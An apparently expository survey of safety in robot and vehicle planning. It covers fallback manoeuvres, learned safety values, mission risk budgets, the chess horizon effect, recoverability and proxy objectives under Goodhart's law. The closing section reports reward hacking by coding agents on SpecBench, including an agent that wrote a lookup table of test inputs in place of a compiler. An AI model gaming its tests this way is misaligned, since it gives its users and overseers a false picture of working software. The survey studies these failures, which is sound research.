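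The fallback must also allow for planning time. While the computer works on a new plan, the car keeps following the old one. If a hazard appears just after the computer reads the sensor data, the new plan won't account for it, and the car may have to wait for the plan after that. Taş and Stiller therefore require a fallback to remain available for two planning delays. If each delay is 0.2 s, a car at 30 m/s would travel 12 m before it could respond.

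Finding a new emergency manoeuvre at every step can take a lot of computation. *Determining the Maximum Time Horizon for Vehicles to Safely Follow a Trajectory* (Magdici, Ye and Althoff) reduces the work by finding the latest moment at which a car can abandon its plan and still escape. The method starts with a long plan based on what other drivers will most likely do. It then computes every position those drivers could reach within the traffic rules and finds when the plan first conflicts with one of these positions. Next it works out how late the car could brake and still stop before that point. Steering may allow an even later escape, so the method searches the remaining interval for the last moment from which it can find a safe emergency manoeuvre. The car can follow the plan until then, while the method looks for a later escape.

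Simulations tested the method on recorded traffic from the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles. In one test, the car started at 16 m/s, 18 m behind a vehicle travelling at about 12 m/s. It could safely follow its first plan for 2 seconds and the next for 1.4 seconds, and these safe intervals became shorter as it got closer to other vehicles. Over the whole test, the method had to compute 7 emergency manoeuvres, while an earlier method that computed one at every step would have needed 95. The guarantee depends on the other drivers obeying the rules used to predict their positions. The tests also allowed the car to brake at up to 10 m/s², near the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road.

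### Backup policies in learned controllers

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can choose unverified actions, so model predictive shielding adds a simpler backup policy. Before each action, a simulation predicts the next state and runs the backup policy from there for a fixed number of steps. If the backup policy brings the system to a safe resting state, the learned controller may act. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The induction proof then requires an accurate simulation but no assumptions about the learned controller.

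Such a backup policy often only stops the robot. A robot that gets too close to an obstacle then halts in front of it, even if it could easily have gone around, and the learned controller gets little chance to discover the better route. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a planner to choose a more useful recovery. The planner looks for the route with the best long-term reward that passes only through states from which the original backup policy could still stop safely. Across 13 simulated tasks, the method overrode the learned controller 76% less often than ordinary shielding and earned 29% more reward once training had settled.

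Moroncelli and Roveda studied a related kind of dead end, in which the robot can stay safe but can't finish its task. In their simulation, a wheeled robot had learned two routes past an obstacle, and a new no-go zone then blocked one of them. A check of the next short action sequence let the robot start along the blocked route because the robot could still brake. Once it got close to the zone, braking was the only safe action its learned policy offered. With this check, the robot completed 81% of episodes without entering the zone and stalled in 15%.

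They then made the robot prefer actions after which its learned policy would probably keep producing safe options. In this task, simulating the next one, two or four decisions barely changed the success rate, which stayed between 80% and 83%, because the simulation still ended before the dead end became visible. Simulating eight raised the rate to 99%.

### Learned safety values

A fallback such as braking may be much more cautious than necessary. A safety value function instead describes the best that any sequence of future actions could achieve. Let l(x) measure how far state x is from breaking a safety limit, with a negative value meaning that it has already broken it. The safety value is:

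V(x) = the maximum, over all possible control sequences, of the minimum of l over all future time

If l is the distance to an obstacle and V(x) is 10 cm, the best control can keep the robot at least 10 cm away forever. If V(x) is negative, a collision is inevitable. Requiring V to be at least zero at the planner's last checked step therefore rules out every final state from which a collision is inevitable, and no others.

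Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, prove that if V is exact and the system starts in a safe state, an acceptable plan will exist at every later round, however short the horizon. This is because the planner can always follow the rest of the previous plan and then the safe continuation that V guarantees. But computing V accurately on a grid is usually practical only for systems with fewer than six state variables. Their robot arm has 14 (a position and a speed for each of seven joints), so they used a neural network to approximate V in tests reported in April 2026.

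The simulated arm, with weakened motors, had to carry a heavy object past a cylinder. Three controllers ran from 100 random starting states at each of five horizons, with time steps of 0.04 s. Plain predictive control checked for collisions only within the horizon. The safety-value controller also applied the learned function at the last step. The third controller used the same function to filter the plain controller's commands, changing them when necessary. The table gives the percentage of trials without a collision.

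| Safety horizon | Plain predictive control | With safety value at last step | With safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (0.24 s) | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 steps (0.32 s) | 70% | 81% | 83% |
| 10 steps (0.40 s) | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| 12 steps (0.48 s) | 83% | 84% | 90% |
| 15 steps (0.60 s) | 84% | 88% | 82% |

The learned value helped a great deal at the shortest horizon but little from 10 steps onwards, where differences of a few points could be due to chance. At six steps, it made the controller about as safe as the plain one at 10 steps, which checks roughly 0.16 s further ahead. However, the safety-value controller needed an average of 34 ms per plan at six steps, while the plain controller needed only 23 ms at 15 steps and avoided collisions slightly more often. In these tests, checking more steps without the learned value was therefore the better use of computing time, though a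 faster implementation of the network might reverse this.

In tests on a real arm with a virtual obstacle and a 0.6 s horizon, the safety-value controller avoided a collision in eight of ten trials, compared with three for plain control and four for the filter. This suggests a larger benefit than in simulation at a similar horizon, but ten trials are too few to estimate its size.

The safety-value controller collided in 83 of the 500 simulated trials. In 72 of these, the solver had failed to satisfy the safety-value condition before the collision, even though the arm's state had counted as safe under the learned function until then. The proof shows that an acceptable plan exists, but the solver still has to find it. Wang and colleagues say that the learned function can change too sharply for the solver to handle. Requiring a larger safety value as a margin can make this worse. A stored fallback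 is meant for such failures, but one taken from the learned function would share any errors in that function.

A learned safety value doesn't remove the need for a long prediction. Wang and colleagues trained theirs using a model of the arm, partly on solutions to simulated control problems, so an error in that model can affect the planner through the value function. The function's only input is the state of the arm, so it applies to the obstacle and load used in training. The real arm carried 7.5 kg instead of the 6.8 kg assumed in training, apparently without trouble, but this doesn't test a large change in load.

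Moving the prediction into training still has advantages, because developers can spend much more time on it there and the planner doesn't have to feed its own predictions back into the model for hundreds of steps. Moroncelli and Roveda trained a network on records of what had happened to their controller to estimate whether safe options would remain over the next several decisions. The network achieved 95% success with the blocked route, compared with 99% for explicit simulation, and 98% with a simulated quadrotor, compared with 93%. When they made the wheeled robot's motors 15 to 30% weaker than its model assumed, the network's success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of explicit simulation's. The network was therefore a good substitute for explicit simulation, although the comparison covers only a limited number of decisions.

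The arm experiment has a similar limit. With a 0.4 s horizon, plain control did nearly as well as control with the learned value, which suggests that most avoidable collisions were decided within that time. In theory the learned value covered the infinite future, but in practice it mostly had to replace a fraction of a second of lookahead. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a learned value could account for hours of unchecked consequences.

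### When stopping is unsafe

Not every machine can use stopping as its fallback. An aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs low, so its fallback has to end on a runway. The right fallback can also change during a manoeuvre. If an engine fails early in a take-off, the pilots can brake. Above a speed calculated beforehand, the remaining runway is too short to stop on, so they continue the take-off on the working engines.

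A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may avoid everything ahead of it and still cause a crash behind. Magdici and colleagues leave out the traffic behind because each driver should avoid the vehicles ahead, a rule that may settle who is to blame but doesn't prevent the crash. To reach the hard shoulder instead, the planner must check much further ahead. If the car reacts in half a second, spends four seconds on each of two lane changes at 30 m/s and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 330 m, compared with 90 m to stop in its lane. The planner also has to predict the traffic in the other lanes for most of the manoeuvre. If it can't, an emergency stop in the lane may still be the best fallback, but the proof covers only collisions with what is ahead.

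Even a small safety correction can be dangerous for a machine that has to keep moving to stay balanced or in the air. In Moroncelli and Roveda's tests, a filter adjusted a quadrotor's thrust to keep it out of a no-fly zone. The quadrotor never entered the zone but crashed in 56% of episodes. Another filter reduced the force in a simulated humanoid's joints to limit its effort, and the humanoid fell in 74% of episodes.

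Some tasks have a point after which stopping no longer restores the earlier situation. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (November 2026), Huang, Wei and colleagues simulated a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base. A language model proposes the plans, and a separate program decides whether each action may go ahead. In one mission, the only working spare part is inside a unit that is switched on. Removing the part permanently damages the connector, so the rover needs approval from Earth.

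The program allows a reversible action unless one of its requirements is known to be false, but it allows an irreversible action only after measurements or a reply from Earth have confirmed every requirement. If the rover can no longer get that confirmation, the program stops it in what the study calls a certified hold. The hold comes with a proof that no policy acting only on confirmed information could carry out the blocked action during the rest of the mission, though this doesn't prove that waiting is harmless.

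Waiting can remove the safe option. In one version of the repair, Earth set below the horizon 925 s after the start, and a request for approval took 308.5 s, so the rover had to send it within 616.5 s. In two of three runs, it sent the request in time, received approval and finished the repair. In the third, the language model didn't propose the request until 723.5 s, and the rover went into a hold. A planner for such a mission has to look far enough ahead to detect when a delay that is harmless now will rule out the repair later.

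In 58 detailed simulation runs, the program blocked all 23 irreversible actions proposed before their requirements had been confirmed. The researchers had inserted four of these, and the language model had proposed the other 19 in normal operation. No hazardous action occurred in these runs or in 21,000 simpler simulations with error-free sensors. A rule that allowed any action not known to be unsafe led to a hazardous action in 7% of the simpler simulations.

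Requiring confirmation before every action was just as safe, but it slowed the rover down and sometimes left it stuck. For example, the rover needed an empty gripper to read the label that would show whether a shelf was free. If it was holding something, it first had to put the object down, which the rule forbade until it had confirmed that a shelf was free. About 1.6% of the simpler simulations under this rule ran out of planning attempts, nearly all because the rover was unsure what its gripper held. This is another form of freezing, and a longer check wouldn't have prevented it.

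The program classified picking up and putting down objects as reversible, based on what these actions do when they succeed. But the rover dropped an object in 10 of 196 attempts, and it could not pick anything up from the ground. Five of the program's 58 runs failed because an object had ended up there. To determine whether it will still have a fallback after an action, a planner also has to check the states that could result if the action fails.

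## Harms that a limited check misses

A planner with a safe fallback can avoid a crash in the next few seconds, but stopping doesn't undo what the machine has already done. Let a window be the part of a plan that the machine carries out between one check and the next. Four kinds of harm can build up or lie hidden even though every window passes its check:

- Small risks add up. A delivery robot accepts a 0.1% risk of hitting someone in each window, and it goes through thousands of windows a year.
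- Slow damage stays under the limit. An irrigation system may lower the water table by up to 5 mm a day, and it lowers it by 2 mm every day for years.
- Effects appear long after the action. A solar-powered rover on the Moon uses too much charge during the day and doesn't survive the night.
- Options disappear for good. A rover drives down a slope too steep for it to climb. It is safe at the bottom but can never leave.

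### Small risks over many windows

If each window carries an independent risk p, the probability of at least one accident in n windows is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.1% per window, this probability is 63% over 1,000 windows. To keep it to 1%, the planner could accept only about 0.001% per window.

| Windows | Total risk at 0.1% each | Limit per window for a 1% total | Margin for that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
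| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 3.09 standard deviations |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 3.72 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001% | 4.26 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.0001% | 4.75 |

The margins assume a Gaussian error and a hazard on one side. They grow slowly as the risk limit tightens, so keeping the extra distance is often practical. It is much harder to get evidence that the margin is large enough. Conformal prediction, for example, would need at least 99,999 recordings for a limit of 0.001%, about a hundred times as many as for 0.1%.

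The calculation also assumes that the risks in different windows are independent. If a single hidden fault, such as a weak brake, caused all the risk in every window, the total could stay as low as 0.1%. Because successive checks overlap, a planner that adds up risks should count only the part of each plan it carries out. Otherwise, a rover that checks six metres for every metre it drives would count the same ground about six times.

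### Budgets for a whole mission

A mission-wide risk budget limits total risk directly. A planner with a budget of 1% subtracts the risk of each window it carries out and must keep the risk of the rest of the mission within what remains. It can use more of the budget on a difficult passage, as it can within a single plan, but the deductions must carry over from plan to plan, even when nothing goes wrong. If the planner restored the full 1% after every safe window and used it all on the next, ten windows would carry a total risk of 9.6%.

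Suppose a plan starts with a 98% chance of finishing the mission safely, but gusts then push the machine to a place where that chance is only 70%. A planner that still demanded 98% might reject every plan and freeze. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, require only that each new plan's chance of success be at least a set share of the old plan's chance, recalculated from the current state. With a share of 99%, the new plan would need a chance of at least 69.3%. An acceptable plan always exists, because the machine can continue with the old one.

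Wang and Gros prove that the chance of completing the mission safely is at least the starting chance multiplied by all the shares. They tested the rule on a simple simulated system with 11 steps. The starting chance was 98% and each of the ten replans had a share of 99%, which guarantees at least an 88.63% chance of success. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded. They attribute the gap to their cautious method of sampling disturbances.

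The shares compound just as risks do. If each of 1,000 replans kept 99% of the guarantee, almost none of it would remain. To lose only 1% in total, the replans would have to keep an average of 99.999% each. The method also predicts to the end of the mission, which a short safety check is meant to avoid.

A planner can make such long predictions if it leaves out most of the detail. *PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) plans for a drone that has to visit up to 100 points and a ground vehicle that carries and recharges it between flights. The mission fails if either vehicle takes more than 600 seconds to complete its part of a flight. The planner predicts only travel times. It calculates the probability that each flight finishes in time, multiplies these probabilities, and looks for the smallest number of flights that keeps the product above 90%.

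With this 10% risk budget, PRO-SPECT's plans failed in 0.6% to 1.8% of simulated missions, depending on the number of points. An older planner called TERRA, which allowed for delays by assuming a shorter flight range, failed in 7.6% of missions with 25 points and 85% with 100. Another planner, RSPECT, also used fixed margins but failed in less than 3% of missions at the same target. But a fixed margin does not control the risk of the whole mission. When the researchers allowed a 50% risk, RSPECT failed in 90% of the 100-point missions and PRO-SPECT in 11%. PRO-SPECT took about 47 minutes to plan for 100 points, while RSPECT took half a second.

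Fowler and colleagues also let the planner revise its plan after each point, so the drone could end a flight early if it was running late. As a result, only one of 1,000 simulated missions failed. Their formula for the revised risk budget sets aside risk for later flights but doesn't deduct the risk of completed ones. If the drone completed a flight with a 5% risk and then replanned the rest at 10%, the total risk would be 14.5%. The formula alone therefore doesn't guarantee a 10% limit for the whole mission, although the cautious plans kept actual failures far below that target. The calculation also assumes that travel times are independent, but a steady headwind would slow every flight.

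### Running totals of slow damage

Slow damage can occur without any randomness. The irrigation system lowers the water table by 2 mm a day, which passes every daily check but adds up to about 2.2 m in three years. A tighter daily limit would only delay the same drop.

The planner can instead keep a running total of the damage in its state, alongside quantities such as battery charge. If the water table is allowed to fall by 500 mm in total, the state after 200 days shows that 100 mm remain. A check that looks only one day ahead can then reject any plan that would exceed the limit. The total has to be part of the state because the right action depends on it. Pumping is acceptable with 100 mm left but not with 1 mm left, even if the field looks the same.

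*Saute RL* (2022) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The system observes its remaining safety budget and learns to stay within it with probability one, rather than on average. Training can start from many different budgets, so one system can learn to respect all of them. Each limit adds a variable to the state. The system can also still break its limits during training, and *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) tries to reduce those violations by adjusting the starting budget automatically as training proceeds. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews later work that extends running totals to limits that must hold at every step. That work includes proofs that planning under such limits can be computationally hard.

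A running total doesn't spread the damage out over time. The irrigation system would use up its 500 mm in 250 days and then have to stop, perhaps in the middle of a growing season. Preventing that requires a longer plan. The total also includes only damage that somebody has measured or predicted, so if a well responds to pumping months later, the total will be too low in the meantime.

### The horizon effect in computer chess

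A plan can also postpone a harm until just after the check ends, so that the harm seems to have gone away. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect in his 1973 paper *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. He traced it to how a program evaluates the positions where it stops searching. Chess programs of the time looked a few plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and then scored the position, largely by counting pieces.

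*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example with a three-ply search. White's bishop can't escape. If it retreats, Black advances a pawn to trap it and captures it soon afterwards. But the program finds a line in which White attacks a knight with a pawn, Black captures the pawn, and White retreats the bishop. These moves use up all three plies, so Black's trapping move falls outside the search. The program counts the bishop as saved and only the pawn as lost.

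After White has lost the pawn, the bishop will still be lost, and the program looks for another delay. It may now give up a rook for a less valuable bishop. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) describes a position that Black could win easily by letting White take a rook. Many early programs would sacrifice four pawns in a row to put off losing the rook, and end up with a draw.

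Later programs reduced the problem with quiescence search, which continues past the normal limit until the position is quiet enough to score. The result depends on which positions count as quiet. The program in Berliner's example already followed captures to their end, but the pawn move that traps the bishop isn't a capture. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program extended each new best line by two plies to see whether its advantage lasted. This exposed threats one move away but could miss those that took two. The Chess Programming Wiki also lists check extensions, which search further when a king is under attack. It quotes Tony Marsland, who still called the defect "unresolved" in 1992. Today's programs find the win in Friedel's rook position within a second or two.

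A car's planner could use the same remedy by continuing its check until an overtaking manoeuvre is complete. However, a robot's predictions get less accurate the further ahead it checks, while a chess program knows the rules exactly and only needs more computing time to search further. The remedy can also miss slow or delayed harms, because the situation may look stable while they develop. For example, a rover parked in the shade shows no sign of instability while its battery drains.

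Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain now and loses the chance of a larger one later. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. The program trades it for a knight, although two quiet bishop moves would have forced its promotion. No piece is in danger, so a check for losses would allow the trade.

### Keeping a way back

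Methods for exploring unknown environments often assume that a system can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. This is unrealistic because some mistakes, such as crashing a helicopter, can't be undone. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) instead require that if an operator recalls a robot at a random time, there is a return policy that gets it home with a probability of at least δ, the safety level.

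That policy can rely only on what the robot knows. Suppose one of two paths leads home, the robot doesn't know which, and a wrong choice is final. A way back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that succeeds often enough across all the possibilities. They prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It first finds the best return policy using a pessimistic estimate of success, then looks for the most informative route that meets the safety level.

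The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a rover modelled on Curiosity, which explored a 2 km by 1 km area of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The researchers measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain's height.

| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
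|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. At a safety level of 0.98, it covered more ground and learned more than twice as much, so the ability to return helped it explore. At a level of 1.0, it couldn't explore. The lower levels gave better results in this one area, but a level of 0.70 permits up to a 30% chance of being unable to return. A simpler 0.98 rule, which used the average probability that each move would succeed, did as badly as no rule.

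The safety level applies to each plan rather than to the whole mission. At every step, the algorithm treats the rover's current position as its new home and plans again. If 100 successive plans each carried an independent 2% chance of getting stuck, the rover would have an 87% chance of getting stuck at least once. The pessimistic estimate should keep each plan's actual chance lower, but only a mission-wide limit on risk would cap the total.

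*Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) considers recovery when a system uses up resources that it can't replace. Moldovan and Abbeel average the risk over everything the robot considers possible, whereas this method limits the risk separately under each model that is still plausible given the data. Suppose a route is harmless under a model with 90% probability but has a 15% risk under the only alternative. The average risk is 1.5%, which would pass a 2% limit, but the route fails when the same limit applies to each model. If every plan fails, the planner takes the least risky one. Its search still ends after a fixed number of steps, so it can miss a dead end further on.

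### A coarse check above a fine one

Astronomers can predict when the Sun will reach a hillside, even if nobody can predict a rover's exact position a week ahead. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) uses such predictions to plan paths for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole. A breakdown in sunlight may do no harm, but the same breakdown in shadow can make the rover miss a later charging period, after which it can't avoid running out of power.

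Their planner divides the map into cells 240 m wide and tracks only the rover's location, the time, the battery charge and the next scientific target. For every combination of location, time and charge, it first calculates the best chance of reaching a safe haven, a place where the rover can stop and get enough sunlight. It then searches for a route through the targets on which the risk of not reaching a haven never exceeds a limit. If the rover breaks down, the planner searches again, and if it finds no acceptable route, it directs the rover toward a haven.

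In the main simulation, breakdowns happened at random about once every 5 km, and each delayed the rover by ten hours. At the worst point of a plan that ignored this risk, the rover had a 23% chance of never reaching safety. With a limit of 2%, the planner found a route that was half a kilometre longer and took 55.9 hours instead of 53.4. The rover failed to reach safety in 1.5% of 10,000 simulated missions. The researchers compared this with the method in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, by Ono, Pavone and colleagues, which also limits the total probability of failure. That method failed in 0.8% of missions and visited very slightly more targets on average, but took two hours to produce its first plan instead of half an hour.

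In a second scenario, the rover had to finish its drive by 31 August with enough charge to survive the lunar night and be half charged again by 26 September. The planner could account for a harm almost four weeks away because it only had to predict sunlight and power use.

The coarse check assumes that the rover can safely cross any cell it permits. It can't detect individual rocks, so the rover still needs a fine check of the next few metres. The coarse check also has to allow for delays that the fine check causes. If the fine check finds no safe path and the rover waits ten hours for help, the rover loses as much time as it would in a breakdown. Lamarre and colleagues assume that breakdowns are independent and happen at a known, constant rate, so a recurring fault could make the true risk higher.

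### What each remedy can catch

The remedies cover different harms, and most of them work only if the designer has thought of the harm in advance.

| Remedy | Accumulated risk | Slow damage | Delayed effects | Lost options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total in the state | Yes, as a risk budget | Yes, if measured | Only if predicted when the planner acts | No |
| Requirement to be able to return | No | No | Only if they block the return | Yes |
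| Coarse long-range check | Yes, if it covers the whole mission | Yes, if modelled | Yes, if modelled | Yes, if modelled |
| Periodic human review | Poorly | Yes, if visible | Often too late | Only before the action |

Human review is the main safeguard against harms that nobody has built into the check. Perseverance's operators, for example, mark sand traps that its software can't recognise. But review works much better for harms that appear quickly. A weekly review of the irrigation system would reveal a 14 mm fall in the water table early enough to change the plan. If the damage took six months to appear, the system would have done another six months of harm before a reviewer could see it.

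A short record of past windows will usually contain no accident, so reviewers can learn little from it about small risks. They can learn more from near misses and from the planner's own risk estimates, if those estimates are accurate.

A review can protect an option only if it comes before the action that would remove it. Moldovan and Abbeel give a signal delay of 16.6 minutes for Mars. In that time, a rover at top speed could drive about 20 m, far enough to enter a crater it can't leave. The rover therefore has to detect that it might not be able to climb back up the slope, and wait at the top for a reply from Earth.

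## Proxy objectives over long plans

A planner that avoids every harm its check can detect may still pursue the wrong goal. Its objective is nearly always a proxy objective, a measurable goal that it optimises in place of what people want. Suppose a warehouse robot scores a point for each parcel it puts on a conveyor belt. Loading parcels normally, it scores 6 points a minute. It could instead spend two minutes driving to the far end of the belt, then take parcels off and put them back on at 12 a minute. Over H minutes, normal loading scores 6H points and reloading scores 12(H − 2), so reloading scores higher only if the planner counts rewards more than four minutes ahead. With a shorter objective horizon, the robot does the work its owner wanted, even though the proxy is flawed.

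Any exploit that takes time to set up behaves like this. Longer plans can also make a proxy less reliable even when there is no loophole, because the planner has more plans to choose from and picks the one with the highest score.

### How picking the best plan inflates its score

Suppose the planner scores a plan by adding up estimates for its H steps, each with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation s. The error in the total score then has standard deviation s√H. This error averages zero for a plan picked at random, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highest because it is good or because its errors are favourable. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) notes that Smith and Winkler described this as the optimizer's curse in 2006.

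*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a study of methods for improving AI agents, gives a bound on the effect. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, and each score has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the winner's score exceeds its true value by at most σ√(2 ln K) on average. This is because the winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors, which averages at most σ√(2 ln K). The bound holds even if the candidates' errors are correlated, which matters here because plans with the same opening steps share the errors in those steps.

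With b choices at each step, there are bᴴ plans, and the logarithm of that number is H ln b. Substituting s√H for σ gives:

average overrating ≤ s√H × √(2H ln b) = sH√(2 ln b)

One factor of √H comes from errors adding up along each plan, and the other from the growing number of plans. With ten choices per step and s = 0.1, the limit is about 0.21 per step.

This doesn't necessarily make long plans worse, because true gains may also grow with H. If the chosen plan's true gain is 1 per step, the overrating is at most 21% of the total gain, whether the plan has five steps or fifty.

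The ratio does get worse if errors persist. For example, a planner might overestimate the value of a location and count that error again at every step it stays there. If each step's error also counts at all later steps, the variance of the total is s²(1² + 2² + ... + H²), or about s²H³/3 for a long plan. The upper bound on the overestimate then grows with the square of the horizon, to roughly sH²√(2 ln b/3).

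| Steps | Number of plans | True gain at 1 per step | Limit on overrating, independent errors | Limit on overrating, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 5 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 | 2.1 | 13 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 20 | 4.3 | 51 |

These are upper limits, and a planner that examines only a small share of possible plans will usually overrate its choice by less. Still, they show why a designer needs to know, before extending the objective horizon, whether scoring errors persist.

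### When more optimisation does harm

An overrated plan can still be the best one available. If true values and errors are Gaussian, independent and equally spread out, then on average half of any increase in score is an increase in true value. A planner that searches harder will overestimate its chosen plan by more, but it will also find better plans.

Experiments with AI systems often show a worse pattern, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true performance peaks and then falls. People usually mean this pattern when they cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that choosing the best of several options with Gaussian noise can't produce such a fall.

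One possible reason that optimising a proxy does harm is that very large errors are too common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the true value plus an independent error. If the error and the true value both follow power laws, and extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, the proxy and the true value become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options, so pushing the proxy higher does harm. If the error can depend on the true value, the harm can be unlimited. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes outcomes ranging from benign, where optimisation stays useful, through weak, where it stops helping, to strong, where it makes things worse.

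Suppose that one plan in a million contains an exploit with an enormous score and a terrible result, and that all other scores are accurate. With ten choices per step, there are 1,000 three-step plans, and the chance that any of them contains an exploit is about 0.1%. There are 10 million seven-step plans, and if exploits are equally common among them, the chance is over 99.99%. A planner that searched them all would almost certainly choose an exploit, even though the proxy would have looked accurate in tests on three-step plans.

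### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that people care about, where more of each is better but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot gets a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it gradually increases that proxy to its maximum.

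Under their first theorem, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value if this process settles down, because the robot gains, however slightly, by taking resources from anything the proxy doesn't count. The second theorem gives conditions under which people's welfare ends up below any chosen level. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns alone can satisfy the first condition.

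They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People value four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so total utility, the sum of the four, is 16. The system optimizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. If it shifts resources evenly, utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four amounts are 5. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero and the other two are at about 7.1. By then the proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1, and utility has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

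An attribute's sensitivity is the utility people gain from it per unit of resource. In the model, small enough improvements in the proxy also improve utility if the proxy contains the attributes that start with the highest sensitivity and the robot wastes no resources. In the example, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity until all four attributes are equal. People can extend the gains by revising the proxy regularly, as long as the robot doesn't change the world too quickly between revisions. If the robot might waste resources, people can guarantee no loss only by switching it off at once.

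*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that, under its assumptions, a capable enough agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A less capable agent can still improve on the present situation.

Limiting the objective horizon can limit what an optimiser achieves with each plan, but not what many plans achieve together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot works in small increments, so their result could apply just as well to a planner that looks one step ahead and replans forever. Each step would trade a little well-being for a little revenue, and together the steps would still go past the best point. In this model, revising the objective in time matters more than shortening its horizon.

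### Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They used small simulated problems, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, where they could calculate both rewards exactly. In each problem they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. They then increased the optimisation pressure, meaning how consistently the system chose its highest-scoring actions instead of acting partly at random.

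The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the rest, even strong optimisation of a flawed proxy didn't cause this drop. The frequency depends on the problems and proxies the researchers chose, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in real systems.

They explain the fall geometrically. Suppose a walker wants to get as far north as possible but is told to go as far as possible in a direction slightly north of east. At first, following the instructions also takes the walker north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. The only way to get further in the instructed direction is to follow the fence south-east, which undoes some of the progress north. In reinforcement learning, the walker's position represents how often the system takes each action in each state, and the fences represent the limits on what any policy can do. Each new fence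 changes the direction of travel. The larger the angle between the proxy and the true goal, the more likely the new direction is to lead away from the true goal.

This suggests that a designer who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and true rewards can have the system stop optimising when further gains in the proxy become too small for the change in behaviour they require. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of problem. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

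Karwowski and colleagues also varied the discount factor, which sets the effective objective horizon. Short-sighted systems had smaller falls, as the argument for short objectives implies, but the correlation was only 0.07, so the discount factor explained about half a percent of the variation. On the fitted line, the average fall grew from 0.3% of the achievable range for a completely short-sighted system to 1% for a very far-sighted one. The quality of the proxy mattered more. The angle between the proxy and the true reward had a correlation of 0.29 with the size of the fall.

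This is only weak evidence against a larger effect in other settings. Random rewards are unlikely to contain exploits that need many steps. The researchers also discounted the true reward at the same rate as the proxy, so their evaluation of short-sighted systems gave little weight to later rewards.

### Reward hacking in long tasks

Most recent evidence about long tasks comes from language-model agents, which use tools such as a command line. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

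*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. A program that met the specification would pass both sets, so *SpecBench* measured reward hacking by the difference in pass rates.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the size of the task. But the 90th-percentile gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points in tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks of over 25,000. One agent that was asked to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

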